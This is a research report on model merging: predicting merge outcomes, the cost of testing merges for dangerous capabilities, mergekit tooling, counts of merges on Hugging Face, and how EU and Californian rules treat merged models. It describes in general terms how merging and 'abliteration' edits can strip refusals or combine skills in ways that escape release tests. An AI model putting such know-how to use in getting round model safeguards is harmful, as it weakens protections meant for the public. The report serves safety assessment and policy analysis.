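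Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, combined 28 measures of a pair of models into one score. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. They then fitted the score on the pairs that did not involve a given task and used it to predict the results for the pairs that did. The distance between the two models' gradients was the most useful measure. *SimMerge* trained a small network on 240 merges of language models to choose the best of three merging methods for a new pair.

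| Predictor | Tested on | Result | New parents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of task vectors (Hidekel and Raviv) | 30 pairings of six image models | Correlation of 0.12 with lost accuracy | Needs no fitting |
| Estimated change in outputs (Hidekel and Raviv) | The same 30 pairings | Correlation of 0.75 with lost accuracy | Needs no fitting |
| 28 combined measures (Zhou and colleagues) | 190 pairs of image models | Correlation of 0.45–0.70 with accuracy kept | Yes, one parent in each pair |
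| Spread of the task vectors (Lee and colleagues) | 14 language-model merges, predicted in advance | 12 outcomes right | Threshold set on 22 earlier merges |
| Learned choice of method (*SimMerge*) | 60 pairs of language models | Closed 65.0% of the gap to the specialist, against 41.8% for the best fixed method | No, only new pairs |

A correlation of 0.45–0.70 explains between a fifth and a half of the variation. That helps in deciding which pairs to merge first but is far too weak to rule out a dangerous pair. The output estimate also becomes less accurate over the full distance of a merge. A single estimate missed the real accuracy by 3.5 to 11.8 points on average, depending on the merging method, and adding a second estimate partway along reduced the error to 1.1–3.2 points. In small trials with language models, the output estimate predicted changes in loss but not which written answers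 would get worse.

The selector in *SimMerge* worked on models with 111 billion weights without retraining, after being trained on models with 7 billion. But it only has to pick a merging method, and the best method can be predictable even when the merged model's score isn't. For models from a new field, *SimMerge* used a version of the selector that kept learning from the results of actual merges.

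Researchers also disagree about whether merging well depends on the individual model or on the pair being merged. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, merged each of several hundred adapters repeatedly with random others and measured how often its new knowledge survived. Knowledge survived best when the base model had nearly known it already, and the size of the weight change hardly mattered. They conclude that survival depends mainly on the adapter, because the best adapters did about equally well with every group of partners. But they had chosen those adapters because they survived every earlier merge with random partners, so this result was almost guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues found that the measures that predicted merging success differed between merging methods, and that some were linked to success under one method and failure under another. Their view is better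 supported, though the evidence comes from image classifiers.

If the finding about base models holds more widely, a dangerous fact that the base model has almost learned would be more likely to survive merging than one that is completely new to it. Tests of the base model would then provide some evidence about its future merges.

All these predictors were built to estimate how much of the parents' ability a merge loses, which is a more basic limitation for safety work because a safety assessor is worried about the rare merge that gains ability. The scaling law from Wang and colleagues has the same problem in that it fits the average loss over many sets of parents very closely, but individual sets vary around that average.

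### Too many merges to test

With n fine-tunes of one base model, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs to merge, so a thousand fine-tunes give 499,500 pairs. If a dangerous-capability test took one hour per model, testing one merge of each pair would take 57 years on one machine.

This counts each pair once, with a single recipe. *SimMerge* uses 85 models and three merging methods, which allow 10,710 two-model merges at equal weights. Merging four of the 85 one after another, in any order and with any of the methods at each step, gives about 1.3 billion plans. Half of these are duplicates, because swapping the first two models changes nothing. Mixing proportions can also vary continuously, so the possible merges can't all be listed.

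The number of possible merges also keeps growing. Adding one fine-tune to a pool of a thousand creates a thousand new pairs, and every published merge can itself become a parent. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) reports that simple averaging can now transfer some abilities between Qwen models of different sizes, at least when the second model has a small share of the average. If that works more widely, testers can't limit their search to fine-tunes of the same base model.

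Most of these merges aren't worth testing. Merging a poetry model with a tax model, for example, is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. But it is hard to choose a short list of merges to test without leaving out a dangerous pair, and a list made when a model is released can't include models trained later.

### Cheaper tests

The simplest improvement is to test what the parents can do when they don't refuse. A tester can remove the refusals first or use questions that models rarely refuse. In the earlier example, parent A would score 80% instead of 8%, and a high score after merging it with a model that refuses less would no longer be surprising. This takes one extra test per parent, so it should be routine. However, a crude method of removing refusals can also damage the model and make it look less capable than it is.

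Complementary skills need a different approach. If a tester can split a dangerous task into steps, they can score every parent on each step and multiply the best scores:

estimated ceiling = (best score on step 1) × (best score on step 2) × …

With a thousand fine-tunes and two steps, this takes 2,000 tests instead of the 499,500 needed to test every pair. For the two lopsided parents, the estimate is 81%, the same as for using them together. The estimate will often be too high, because real merges, like the Japanese one, lose some of both skills. It can also be too low, because a merge sometimes beats its best parent at a single step. A tester should therefore add a few points. Some tasks don't divide neatly into steps, and nobody seems to have checked this method against real merges.

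Testing actual merges is still worthwhile for the likeliest combinations. A sensible short list would pair the most capable biology or cybersecurity fine-tunes with strong reasoning models and with popular uncensored ones. The threshold from Lee and colleagues could help exclude merges that will probably collapse, since a model that can barely write poses little threat. The tester should then search for a good recipe, as a determined user would, because a single merge with default settings could badly underestimate what a pair can do, as it would have for the Japanese merge.

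## What does a merge cost, and who can make one?

Averaging two finished models costs a few dollars, even when each has 397 billion weights, and takes little more skill than editing a text file. Testing whether the result is any good costs much more. For small models, testing can cost more than a short fine-tuning run.

### The standard tool

The best-known merging software is still mergekit. Its users describe a merge in a short text file, written in a format called YAML, that names the parents, the method and any settings. This is a complete file for a weighted average of two models:

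```
merge_method: linear
models:
  - model: first-parent
    parameters:
      weight: 0.6
  - model: second-parent
    parameters:
      weight: 0.4
dtype: bfloat16
```

With Arcee AI's *mergekit*, one command runs the merge and writes the new checkpoint and a draft model card, and another uploads them. The project's documentation lists 15 families of methods, including averaging, SLERP, TIES, DARE and layer stacking.

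mergekit doesn't need enough memory for a whole model, because it loads only the tensors required for the current step. Averaging two versions of one of GPT-3's attention matrices, for example, takes about 0.9 GB for both versions and the result, although each full checkpoint would take up 350 GB. The software can run entirely on an ordinary processor, or faster on a graphics processor with as little as 8 GB of memory.

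People can also merge models without installing anything. Goddard and colleagues provide tutorial notebooks and a web page where the user uploads a configuration file or picks a ready-made one, enters a Hugging Face access token, names the new model and clicks a button. A separate company, FrankensteinAI, runs a hosted version with a gallery and leaderboard of merged models.

Arcee AI still maintains mergekit, but slowly. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a page of project statistics, lists version 0.1.5 as released in late October 2026. In the preceding year, 15 people had made 32 code changes, and 276 issues were open. Goddard had made 249 of the project's 311 changes overall.

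Mergekit's licence has changed twice. In February 2025, Arcee AI announced in *Meet MergeKit v0.1* a licence under which large companies might have to pay to use mergekit in production. Atkins (2025) explains in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* that uncertainty about the terms put developers off, so the company went back to the open-source LGPL on 31 October 2025. Businesses can now use mergekit freely, but anyone who distributes a modified version must publish the changes.

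### Averaging two 397-billion-weight models

The Rio 3.5 merge is a useful example because its parents are so large. At two bytes per weight, each parent's checkpoint takes up 794 GB. Averaging them means reading both and writing one new checkpoint of the same size:

- Data read: 2 × 794 GB ≈ 1.6 TB
- Data written: 794 GB ≈ 0.8 TB
- Time at 1 GB per second: 2,382 seconds, or about 40 minutes

Each weight needs two multiplications and one addition, so the whole merge takes 3 × 397 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² operations. A processor doing only 10¹⁰ operations per second would finish them in two minutes, so disk speed matters more than processor speed.

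The usual estimate for training is six operations per weight per token. Only the weights that the model uses for a given token count, which is 17 billion in this case. Training on one billion tokens therefore takes

6 × (17 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 10²⁰ operations

or about 86 million times as many as the merge.

The difference in price is much smaller. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a rental price of $3.49 per hour for a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, the median across 41 providers in the week of 5 October 2026. The merge doesn't need a graphics processor, but renting one for the 40 minutes it takes would cost $2.33. Downloading both parents at one gigabit per second would take another 3.5 hours and uploading the result 1.8, for a total of about six hours and $21, plus 2.4 TB of disk space. If a graphics processor sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the training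 run would take 71 processor-hours and cost about $250, roughly 12 times as much as the merge.

Merging saves more on equipment, because the merge needs only one ordinary computer with a large disk. Updating every weight of this model would take about 2.7 TB of memory, scaled up from the figure Hu and colleagues report for GPT-3, or 34 of these processors working together. Training an adapter takes less memory, but the frozen weights alone, at two bytes per weight, would fill ten of the processors.

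### How fast are real merges?

The assumed disk speed is realistic. In *MergePipe*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) merged fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B on a server with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor. Averaging two of them took 31 seconds and involved 32 GB of data, or about 1 GB per second.

They argue that reading the parents' files, rather than doing the arithmetic, makes merging slow. This fits averaging, but DARE took 79 seconds and TIES took 404 seconds with the same amount of data. TIES probably takes longer because it ranks the weight changes by size. If these times grew in proportion to model size, averaging two 397-billion-weight models would take about 26 minutes, DARE just over an hour, and TIES about five and a half hours.

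MergePipe, an alternative to ordinary merging scripts, reads only the parts of each parent model that it ranks as most important. With 20 parents, this cut the time for a TIES merge from 20 minutes to 6. But it read only 2% as much data, so the result differs from a full TIES merge. MergePipe was slower than the ordinary method for averaging two models.

### Testing costs more than merging

A merge takes so little compute that people are tempted to try many recipes, but somebody then has to test each one. In the pipeline that Song and Zheng describe, the last step is to evaluate the merged model on every parent's task, so adding parents also makes testing more work.

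The search for the Japanese mathematics merge shows how quickly this adds up. Akiba and colleagues tried 1,000 recipes and tested each on 1,069 problems. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token. If the average answer was 200 tokens long, testing one merge took

2 × 1,069 × 200 ≈ 428,000 operations per weight

Making the merge takes perhaps ten operations per weight, so testing accounted for almost all of the computation.

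Fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight per token, three times as many as running the model. One pass of fine-tuning over as much text as each merge is tested on would therefore take as much compute as testing three merges, and the full search is equivalent to about 333 such passes. Even with Crisostomi's 50-fold saving, a search would be equivalent to about seven. The evolved merge did beat fine-tuning on the same problems, so the search was worthwhile for its result, but it wasn't a low-compute substitute for training.

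*Athanor* gives more recent prices. Four AI agents spent 104 hours improving a 4-billion-weight Qwen model by training and merging, and requested 255 full evaluations on six kinds of task. Evaluation took 22% of the 3,315 available processor-hours, or about 2.9 processor-hours ($10) per evaluation. Merging two models of this size requires moving about 24 GB of data, which takes 24 seconds at 1 GB per second and costs about two cents.

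One evaluation is often not enough to judge a merge. The agents retested 23 of their best candidates, and 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average afterwards. The first scores were too high by an average of 0.4 points, which matters when a typical merge gains only about one point.

A simple recipe can also need many tests. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* explains that a greedy soup requires an evaluation after each attempt to add a model. With 72 fine-tunes, as in the original experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, ranking the models takes 72 tests and building the soup takes up to 71 more.

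No merging method is reliable enough to make this testing unnecessary. Among the 240 pairs used to train *SimMerge*, plain averaging gave the best result for 96, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. In mathematics, TIES closed 83% of the gap between the weaker parent and the specialist on separate test pairs, but its multilingual merges scored below the weaker parent. *SimMerge* can choose a method without testing the candidates, but only because its developers had already tested all three methods on the 240 pairs, a total of 720 merged models.

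### Running the result

Running the 397-billion-weight merge at two bytes per weight takes at least ten 80 GB processors, which cost about $35 an hour, or $25,000 for 30 days. An hour of testing would cost more than making the merge.

Compression can lower this cost to about $5,000 a month. At 2.5 bits per weight, as in tarruda's copy of Rio, the model takes up about 124 GB and fits on two such processors. But compression can change the model's scores, so anyone planning to serve the compressed version should test it.

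### What a beginner can do, and what goes wrong

A beginner can make a working merge by copying somebody else's configuration file and changing the model names. One merge published on Hugging Face, which has the standard mergekit description, uses DARE and TIES to combine four models of about 350 million weights each. The four models total less than 3 GB, so reading them should take only a few seconds. Noticing that a merge has gone wrong is harder, because a faulty recipe can still produce a complete set of files.

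#### Tokenizers and chat templates

By default, mergekit gives the merged model every token that any parent has. If a parent lacks a token, mergekit fills in the missing row of weights from the base model, from the only parent that has the token, or from an average of the parents that do. This lets the merge run, but it doesn't train that parent to use the token.

A chat template formats the user's messages and the model's replies into the text the model reads. The automatic setting picks the most common template among the parents. If two weak parents share one template and the strongest parent uses another, the merged model will receive every conversation in a format its strongest parent never learned, and it may write poor answers or fail to stop at the end of a reply. The user can choose a template by hand, but has to know there is a problem.

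#### Mismatched parts

Before merging Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, developers checked that both models had the same tensor names, shapes, number formats and configuration, according to the merge's description on FriendliAI. These matches mean the weights can be added, but they don't show that the merged model will work.

New model designs cause further trouble. In July 2026, a hobbyist called ZeroXClem merged four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-9B on a rented graphics processor. The configuration file has about a dozen lines, but the model card, copied by FriendliAI (2026), describes several problems:

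- Some of the models lacked an optional part that predicts several tokens at once, so mergekit left it out of the merge.
- The merged model's settings still listed that part, so compressed copies wouldn't load until ZeroXClem corrected the settings.
- A file needed for image input was missing at first.
- DELLA, a method related to DARE, would have divided zero by zero in one type of layer, so ZeroXClem used Model Stock instead.

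A beginner could have fixed the missing file by following instructions, but diagnosing the division by zero takes some understanding of both the merging method and the model. The finished merge scored 71.2% on ARC-Challenge, against 71.1% for the base model.

#### Broken merges that look finished

Custom code can fail without any error message. Hugging Face's *codegen mono multi* describes a set of merges, some of which were withdrawn after the alignment code was found to have skipped tensors whose names it didn't recognise. The corrected code stops if it can't classify at least 99% of the relevant weights. The people who made these merges published them so that others could check their research, and they still missed the mistake at first, so a beginner could easily miss it too.

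A merge can also load and write fluently but be no better than its base. Featherless AI's *qwen3.5 9b terminal merge* describes a model combining 16 fine-tunes, with proportions optimised for writing computer commands. Its first results looked promising, but a new 60-task evaluation on 17 March 2026 put it slightly below the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B.

A merge can also seem better simply because its maker tested it with different settings. For the merge in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 27B Omnimerge v4*, the maker reran the benchmarks in May 2026 with the same settings for the new merge, an earlier merge and the base model, and replaced the earlier figures.

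### Can coding agents do the work?

*Athanor* is good evidence that AI agents can now choose and run merges without human help. Zhou and colleagues gave each of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a server with eight GPUs and asked them to raise a model's score as high as possible. The agents received no research advice and couldn't use outside models to teach theirs, but their starter code included mergekit.

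The agents chose which models to merge and in what proportions. One agent averaged models that three of the agents had trained. Another enlarged a model's task vector by 20–30%, which improved logic but lost some knowledge. The best score from a single agent's training was 61.7, and merging and enlarging task vectors raised it to 65.5. After the first 21 hours, every new record came from a model that combined several agents' training.

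That gain of 3.8 points relied on training that other agents had done, and Zhou and colleagues didn't report how much the best model would have improved if the agents had spent the same time training it further. The final model performed about as well as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and cost about $11,800 in total. The agents' computing accounted for $1,074 of this, and most of the rest went to training and evaluation.

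An agent can replace much of the skill needed for merging, at least when it has working tools and reliable tests. It is less clear how well agents cope with a badly documented model on a hobbyist's computer. People have published merging instructions for agents, such as Open Skill Index's *Skilllibrary model-merging*, which covers choosing a method and checking the result on benchmarks. Their existence doesn't show how often agents follow them successfully.

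Agents may also help with direct weight edits. Hugging Face's *Exploring Direct Tensor Manipulation in Language Models* describes Tensor Slayer, in which a large AI model examines a smaller model's weights, recommends changes, and explains each one. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that an edit will help, so these edits need the same testing as a merge.

### When merging beats cheap fine-tuning

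For a small model and a simple goal, merging saves very little. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the processor speed assumed earlier, that takes ten minutes and costs 58 cents. Even if the real run were ten times less efficient, it would cost less than one evaluation in *Athanor*.

Agents have made fine-tuning easier too. In the benchmark *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a small base model on a chosen test. At $3.49 an hour, the GPU time costs about $35, and running the agent costs extra. The rules count swapping in a different model as cheating, but outside the benchmark that is often the most sensible choice. For someone who wants a coding model, it makes sense to check whether a good one already exists before merging or training anything.

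Merging saves much more when the parents were expensive to train or their training data is private. Reinforcement learning took 40% of the processor-hours in *Athanor*, or about $4,600 worth. Anyone with the resulting checkpoints could average them for a few cents, while a $35 fine-tuning run would be unlikely to reproduce them.

Merging only helps if suitable parent models exist. No published fine-tune contains a company's new product manual, so a company that wants a model to know the manual has to put it in the prompt, let the model look it up, or train on it. If the company trains its own fine-tune, merging that with a strong public reasoning model from the same base could save it from repeating the reasoning training, but it would still have to pay to test both skills.

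## What share of open-model derivatives are merges?

The best public data suggest that merges made up roughly 1–3% of all model derivatives on Hugging Face in early 2025, and 3–9% of language model derivatives. Nobody seems to have published an exact figure. Both ranges are uncertain, mainly because most uploaders don't say which models theirs came from.

### How Hugging Face records a derivative

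Hugging Face builds a model's family tree from metadata at the top of its model card. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the uploader can name the model's parent in the `base_model` field, or list two or more parents for a merge. The site then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. The uploader can override this with the `base_model_relation` field.

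Tags are separate from these fields, so an uploader can add any tag, including "merge", whatever the relation field says. A model can have the "merge" tag without the merge relation, for instance if somebody compresses a merge and copies its tags to the new page.

How much of a model card is filled in automatically depends on the software. mergekit drafts a card that normally lists the parent models and includes the tags "merge" and "mergekit". Some training software also writes cards, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found wording such as "automatically generated" in the cards of about 30% of derivatives. For quantized copies, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* tells uploaders to add the link to the parent model themselves. A merge made with a homemade script also lists its parents only if the uploader enters them by hand, which is not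 required.

None of the four relations describes a direct weight edit, so an edited model is usually counted as a fine-tune even if nobody trained it.

### What researchers have counted

In the largest study, Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of 1.86 million models, nearly everything on the site in mid-2025. They found merges "considerably more rare" than the other three kinds of derivative but didn't publish the number of merges. By itself, the ranking shows only that merges were less than a quarter of recorded derivatives, since each of the other kinds was more common.

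They then left merges out of their main analysis, because a model with several parents doesn't fit into a family tree. That analysis covered 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. They also mention Rahman and colleagues' earlier map of the site's supply chain, which has 402,654 nodes.

In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped a smaller, better-documented part of the site, with about 63,000 models. They report that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, but don't give the two rates.

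Other studies count derivatives in ways that hide merges:

- *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models that account for 97.6% of all downloads. When it traces a download back to the original developer, it follows only the first parent listed. A merge of a Chinese model and an American one can therefore count towards either country, depending on the order in which its maker typed the names.
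- Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models. A merge that lists only hobbyists' fine-tunes as its parents drops out, even if all of them descend from one of those leading models.
- Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 113,000 derivatives. It mentions merging as one way to make them but doesn't say how many were merges.

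### An estimate from the number of links

The figures from Horwitz and colleagues allow a rough count of merges, because a merge has more than one parent. If every model except the founder of each family had exactly one parent, then

links = models − founders

The map has about 63,000 models in 28 separate families, each with at least one founder that has no parent. Without merges, every other model would have only one parent, so the map could have at most about 62,970 links. It has more than 65,000, and merges would explain the extra links, which number at least roughly 2,000.

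The estimated number of merges depends on how many parents each one lists, because a merge with two parents adds one extra link and a merge with four adds three. Almost a third of the mapped models, about 21,000, belong to the main family of language models. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that merging was 35 times rarer outside that family.

| Average parents listed per merge | Estimated merges | Share of all mapped models | Share of language models |
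|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,028 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,014 | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 676 | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Nearly every mapped model is a derivative, so these are also approximate shares of derivatives. They are too low if the map has many more than 28 founders, which is likely because merging models from two seemingly unrelated families joins the families but leaves both founders in place. They are too high if some models list several parents without being merges. Rounding the totals adds more error, since 500 more or fewer models would change the number of extra links by a quarter.

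Declared merges should be easy to count exactly. The dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, has a column that lists each model's relation to its parent. Anyone can download the dataset and count the rows marked "merge".

### The same merge, five different shares

The first 100 rows of that dataset show that the answer depends heavily on what one counts. Of these, 33 have one of the four relations: 22 fine-tunes, nine quantized copies, one adapter and one merge. The rows date from March 2025 and contain models that were popular at the time, so they are not a random sample.

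| What is counted | Merges | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled derivatives | 1 | 33 | 3.0% |
| Quantized copies left out | 1 | 24 | 4.2% |
| Text models only | 1 | 23 | 4.3% |
| Text models only, quantized copies left out | 1 | 15 | 6.7% |
| Recent downloads of all labelled derivatives | 807 | 24.5 million | 0.003% |

The sample contains only one merge, so the percentages are almost useless as estimates for the whole site. But that merge makes up 3% or 6.7% of the sample depending on two reasonable choices, and its share of downloads is about a thousandth of its share of models.

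The download comparison is unfair because this merge was only three days old, while most of the 24.5 million downloads went to a few official releases that had been available for months. People also often download a merge as a quantized copy, and those downloads count toward the copy rather than the merge. Horwitz and colleagues allowed for this by adding up the downloads of each model's descendants. By that measure, merged language models had 30% more influence than unmerged models with the same parent. They note that this doesn't show that merging is the cause, because people may choose popular models to merge.

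Quantized copies also affect the merges' share in the much larger Qwen family. By August 2026 it had 151,448 derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. If all of these are among the derivatives, excluding them cuts the total by 19% and raises the merges' share by nearly a quarter. A hypothetical 5,000 merges, for example, would be 3.3% of the full total and 4.1% of the reduced one.

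Counting by tag changes the total even more. Hugging Face counted 113,000 models that name a Qwen model as their base, but more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen.

### What the counts get wrong

#### Missing parents

Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models have a declared parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch, but many must be undeclared derivatives.

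Derivatives that don't name a parent could make the true share higher or lower. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models name a parent, that 3% of those 30 are merges, and that half of the other 70 are also derivatives. If none of those 35 undeclared derivatives are merges, the true share is 1.4%. If merges are twice as common among them as among the declared models, it is 4.6%. mergekit's automatic model cards are a reason to expect fewer merges among the undeclared models, while homemade scripts and deliberate concealment are reasons to expect more.

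A merge whose card names only one parent, as the original card for Rio 3.5 did, also looks like a fine-tune.

#### Wrong labels

At least three of the 33 labels in the sample look wrong. One model labeled a fine-tune is a compressed copy, and another is listed as its own parent. One model labeled as quantized is a fine-tune of a quantized model. A fourth label, "fine-tune" for a model with its refusals removed, is doubtful. Errors at this rate would have little effect on the count of fine-tunes, but they could easily outnumber the merges.

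#### Descendants of merges

The site counts a fine-tune of a merge as a fine-tune, and a compressed merge as a quantized copy. If somebody publishes a merge and other people publish five compressed copies and one fine-tune of it, the site records one merge among seven models, even though all seven contain merged weights. Counting all seven is more useful for tracing where a model's abilities came from.

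A similar problem arises when someone merges models, trains the result further and publishes only the trained version. They might call it a merge, a fine-tune or an original model, and each label would be partly right.

#### Mass uploads

A few accounts can distort the count because merging takes so little compute. A script that published one merge an hour would add 8,760 in a year, at least four times the estimate for the whole 2025 map. Lambert and Brand found a spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 that came mostly from spam, even though they had excluded models with five downloads or fewer.

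A higher download threshold would remove more of the spam but also most real models. In the August 2026 report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Counting the accounts that publish merges would be a better check, because a script that uploads many merges from one account would count only once.

Automated uploads are becoming more common. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, counting datasets and apps as well as models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a news summary of the platform's autumn report. Agents can already choose and run merges, so a research agent that uploaded every attempt could soon produce more merges than hobbyists do.

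#### Image models

Merging is probably far more common among image models than the 35-fold difference suggests. Hobbyists have merged versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion since soon after its 2022 release, often with a tool built into their image software. That software doesn't fill in Hugging Face's fields, and people share many of the merged models on other sites. The ratio from Horwitz and colleagues therefore compares declared merges on one site, and part of the gap may come from differences in how people document their models.

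### What the weights could add

Horwitz and colleagues want researchers to fill in missing links between parent models and their derivatives by examining the models themselves. This approach suits merges of closely related models because the lineage tests used on Rio 3.5 can estimate each parent's share from the weights.

Researchers could estimate the share of merges from a random sample instead of testing all three million models. If they sampled 1,000 derivatives and could identify every merge among them, a true share of 3% would usually produce an estimate between 2% and 4%. At 16 GB each, typical for a model with 8 billion weights, the files would total 16 TB and take about 36 hours to download at one gigabit per second.

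Choosing candidate parents for each model is harder than downloading the files. The resulting share would also be a minimum, since the tests miss unpublished parents and work poorly on heavily compressed copies.

The same sample could give the first good count of direct edits. An edit that removes refusals typically leaves many matrices identical to the parent's and changes the others along very few directions, while full fine-tuning slightly changes nearly all the weights. Adapters would complicate the comparison because they also change matrices along few directions.

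### From the 2024 wave to 2026

Merges were most visible in early 2024, when they dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard. There is no published yearly count to show whether they have become more or less common since then.

Hugging Face had 1.86 million models when Laufer and colleagues collected their data and 3.19 million in late October 2026, according to its *Models* page. The number of merges would have had to grow by about 70% to keep the same share.

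Merges may have become less common relative to quantized copies. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of models labelled as GGUF grew by 464%, while the number labelled as Transformers, the standard software library for language models, grew by 16%. mergekit normally produces models in the Transformers format, so merges belong mostly to the slower-growing group. But some of the GGUF increase could come from people labelling old files, and a small category such as merges could have grown rapidly without much effect on the Transformers total.

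Even if the share of merges is falling, people could still be publishing many new ones. Qwen models gained about 180–210 derivatives a day in those seven months, and their total had passed 170,000 by the autumn report. If 3–9% of the new derivatives were merges, as in the 2025 estimate for language models, people were publishing about 5 to 19 new Qwen merges a day.

Laufer and colleagues expected merging to become more popular, and noted that it could eventually join nearly all the families on the site into one. This could happen even if merges stayed rare, because one merge can connect two families with thousands of members each.

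### Copies with safeguards removed

Edited copies without safeguards are easier to find than merges because their makers advertise them. In late October 2026, four of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Hobbyists call a model "abliterated" when someone has edited its weights to remove its refusals. Three of the four models generate text, and one generates images.

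The four copies had about 2.2 million, 1.7 million, 27,000 and 9,000 downloads. The trending list favours models that are suddenly popular, so such copies are certainly not 13% of the whole site. The names also don't prove that the edits worked or were made without training, since people remove refusals by fine-tuning too.

These copies appear quickly. Two of the four come from the same large model, and the earlier one was online within about a day of the original's last update. The 2025 dataset gives exact creation times for another model, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and its derivatives. A copy with refusals removed appeared 49 hours after the original, and a merge with the original as a parent appeared after 65 hours.

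## Do release tests and laws cover changes made without training?

Release tests and laws mostly don't cover changes made without training. The European Union's main test for a modified model is based on training compute, and an outsider's merge uses almost none. Some developers of open-weight models now test what their models can do after malicious fine-tuning, but the tests they have described don't include merges with other people's fine-tunes.

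### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

The Act doesn't specify when somebody who changes a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for this is

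compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the person can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. (The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced.)

The Commission expects a change this large to alter a model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It therefore leaves smaller changes to the original provider's risk assessment.

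The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to its web page summarising the rules, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The underlying test doesn't seem to have changed, since Tse and colleagues described it in the same terms in November 2026.

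### Applying the rule to a merge

The Commission mentions merging twice, but never in its section on people who modify other companies' models. First, if a provider merges weights while developing its own model, the result still counts as the same model. The provider's duties continue, including continuous risk assessment if the model has systemic risk. Second, anyone calculating a model's cumulative training compute has to include the compute that trained any weights merged into it. (They don't have to include the compute that trained the teacher model in distillation.)

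Cumulative compute determines whether a model passes 10²⁵ operations. It is less clear whether the one-third rule also uses cumulative compute, or whether pretraining that the parent models share counts once or twice.

Suppose a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and two fine-tunes of it, A and B, each took another 0.6 × 10²⁴. Someone then averages A and B. If A is treated as the original model, its total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁴.

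| What counts as the modification's compute | Operations | Share of A's total | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the averaging | about 10¹² | one ten-trillionth | No |
| B's fine-tuning as well | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 6% | No |
| All of B's training, including the shared pretraining | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 100% | Yes |

The first reading is the most natural for ordinary models, because the Commission defines their training compute as compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The other two are easier to defend for models with systemic risk, where the measure is cumulative compute. But under the third, almost anyone who averaged two fine-tunes of the same base would become a provider, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of catching only significant changes.

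The answer can also depend on whether the person can estimate A's training compute. If they can't, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²², and B's fine-tuning alone exceeds it.

A fourth reading does not depend on compute. The compute criterion is only indicative, and the Commission says that each case must still be assessed individually. Someone whose merge clearly gained a dangerous capability could therefore count as a provider, however little compute they used. This reading fits the purpose of the rule best, but somebody would have to test the merge to discover the change.

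Both parents in the example are below 10²⁵ operations, but the merge's cumulative total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ even if the shared pretraining counts only once, so the Act would presume the merge to be among the most advanced models. Under the first two readings, though, its maker would not be a provider, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

Becoming a provider could involve little work for a model without systemic risk, because the duties cover only the modification and a merge uses no new training data to summarise. For a model with systemic risk, whoever made the merge would have to notify the Commission and carry out the full risk assessment. The Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, which may exclude many hobbyists.

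### Rules outside Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also relies on compute. It applies to developers who have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting those used for fine-tuning or other material modifications they make to an earlier model. Someone who averages two finished models hasn't used that much compute for training, so the law probably doesn't cover them even if it covers the developers of both parent models.

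An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning as a derivative of the original model. The original developer would have had to take precautions against harm from such derivatives. A fine-tuner would have become the responsible developer only after using 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill would have covered direct weight edits regardless of how much compute they used. But it would have made developers responsible for changes they couldn't see or stop, and it didn't specify how to divide responsibility for a merge of two companies' models.

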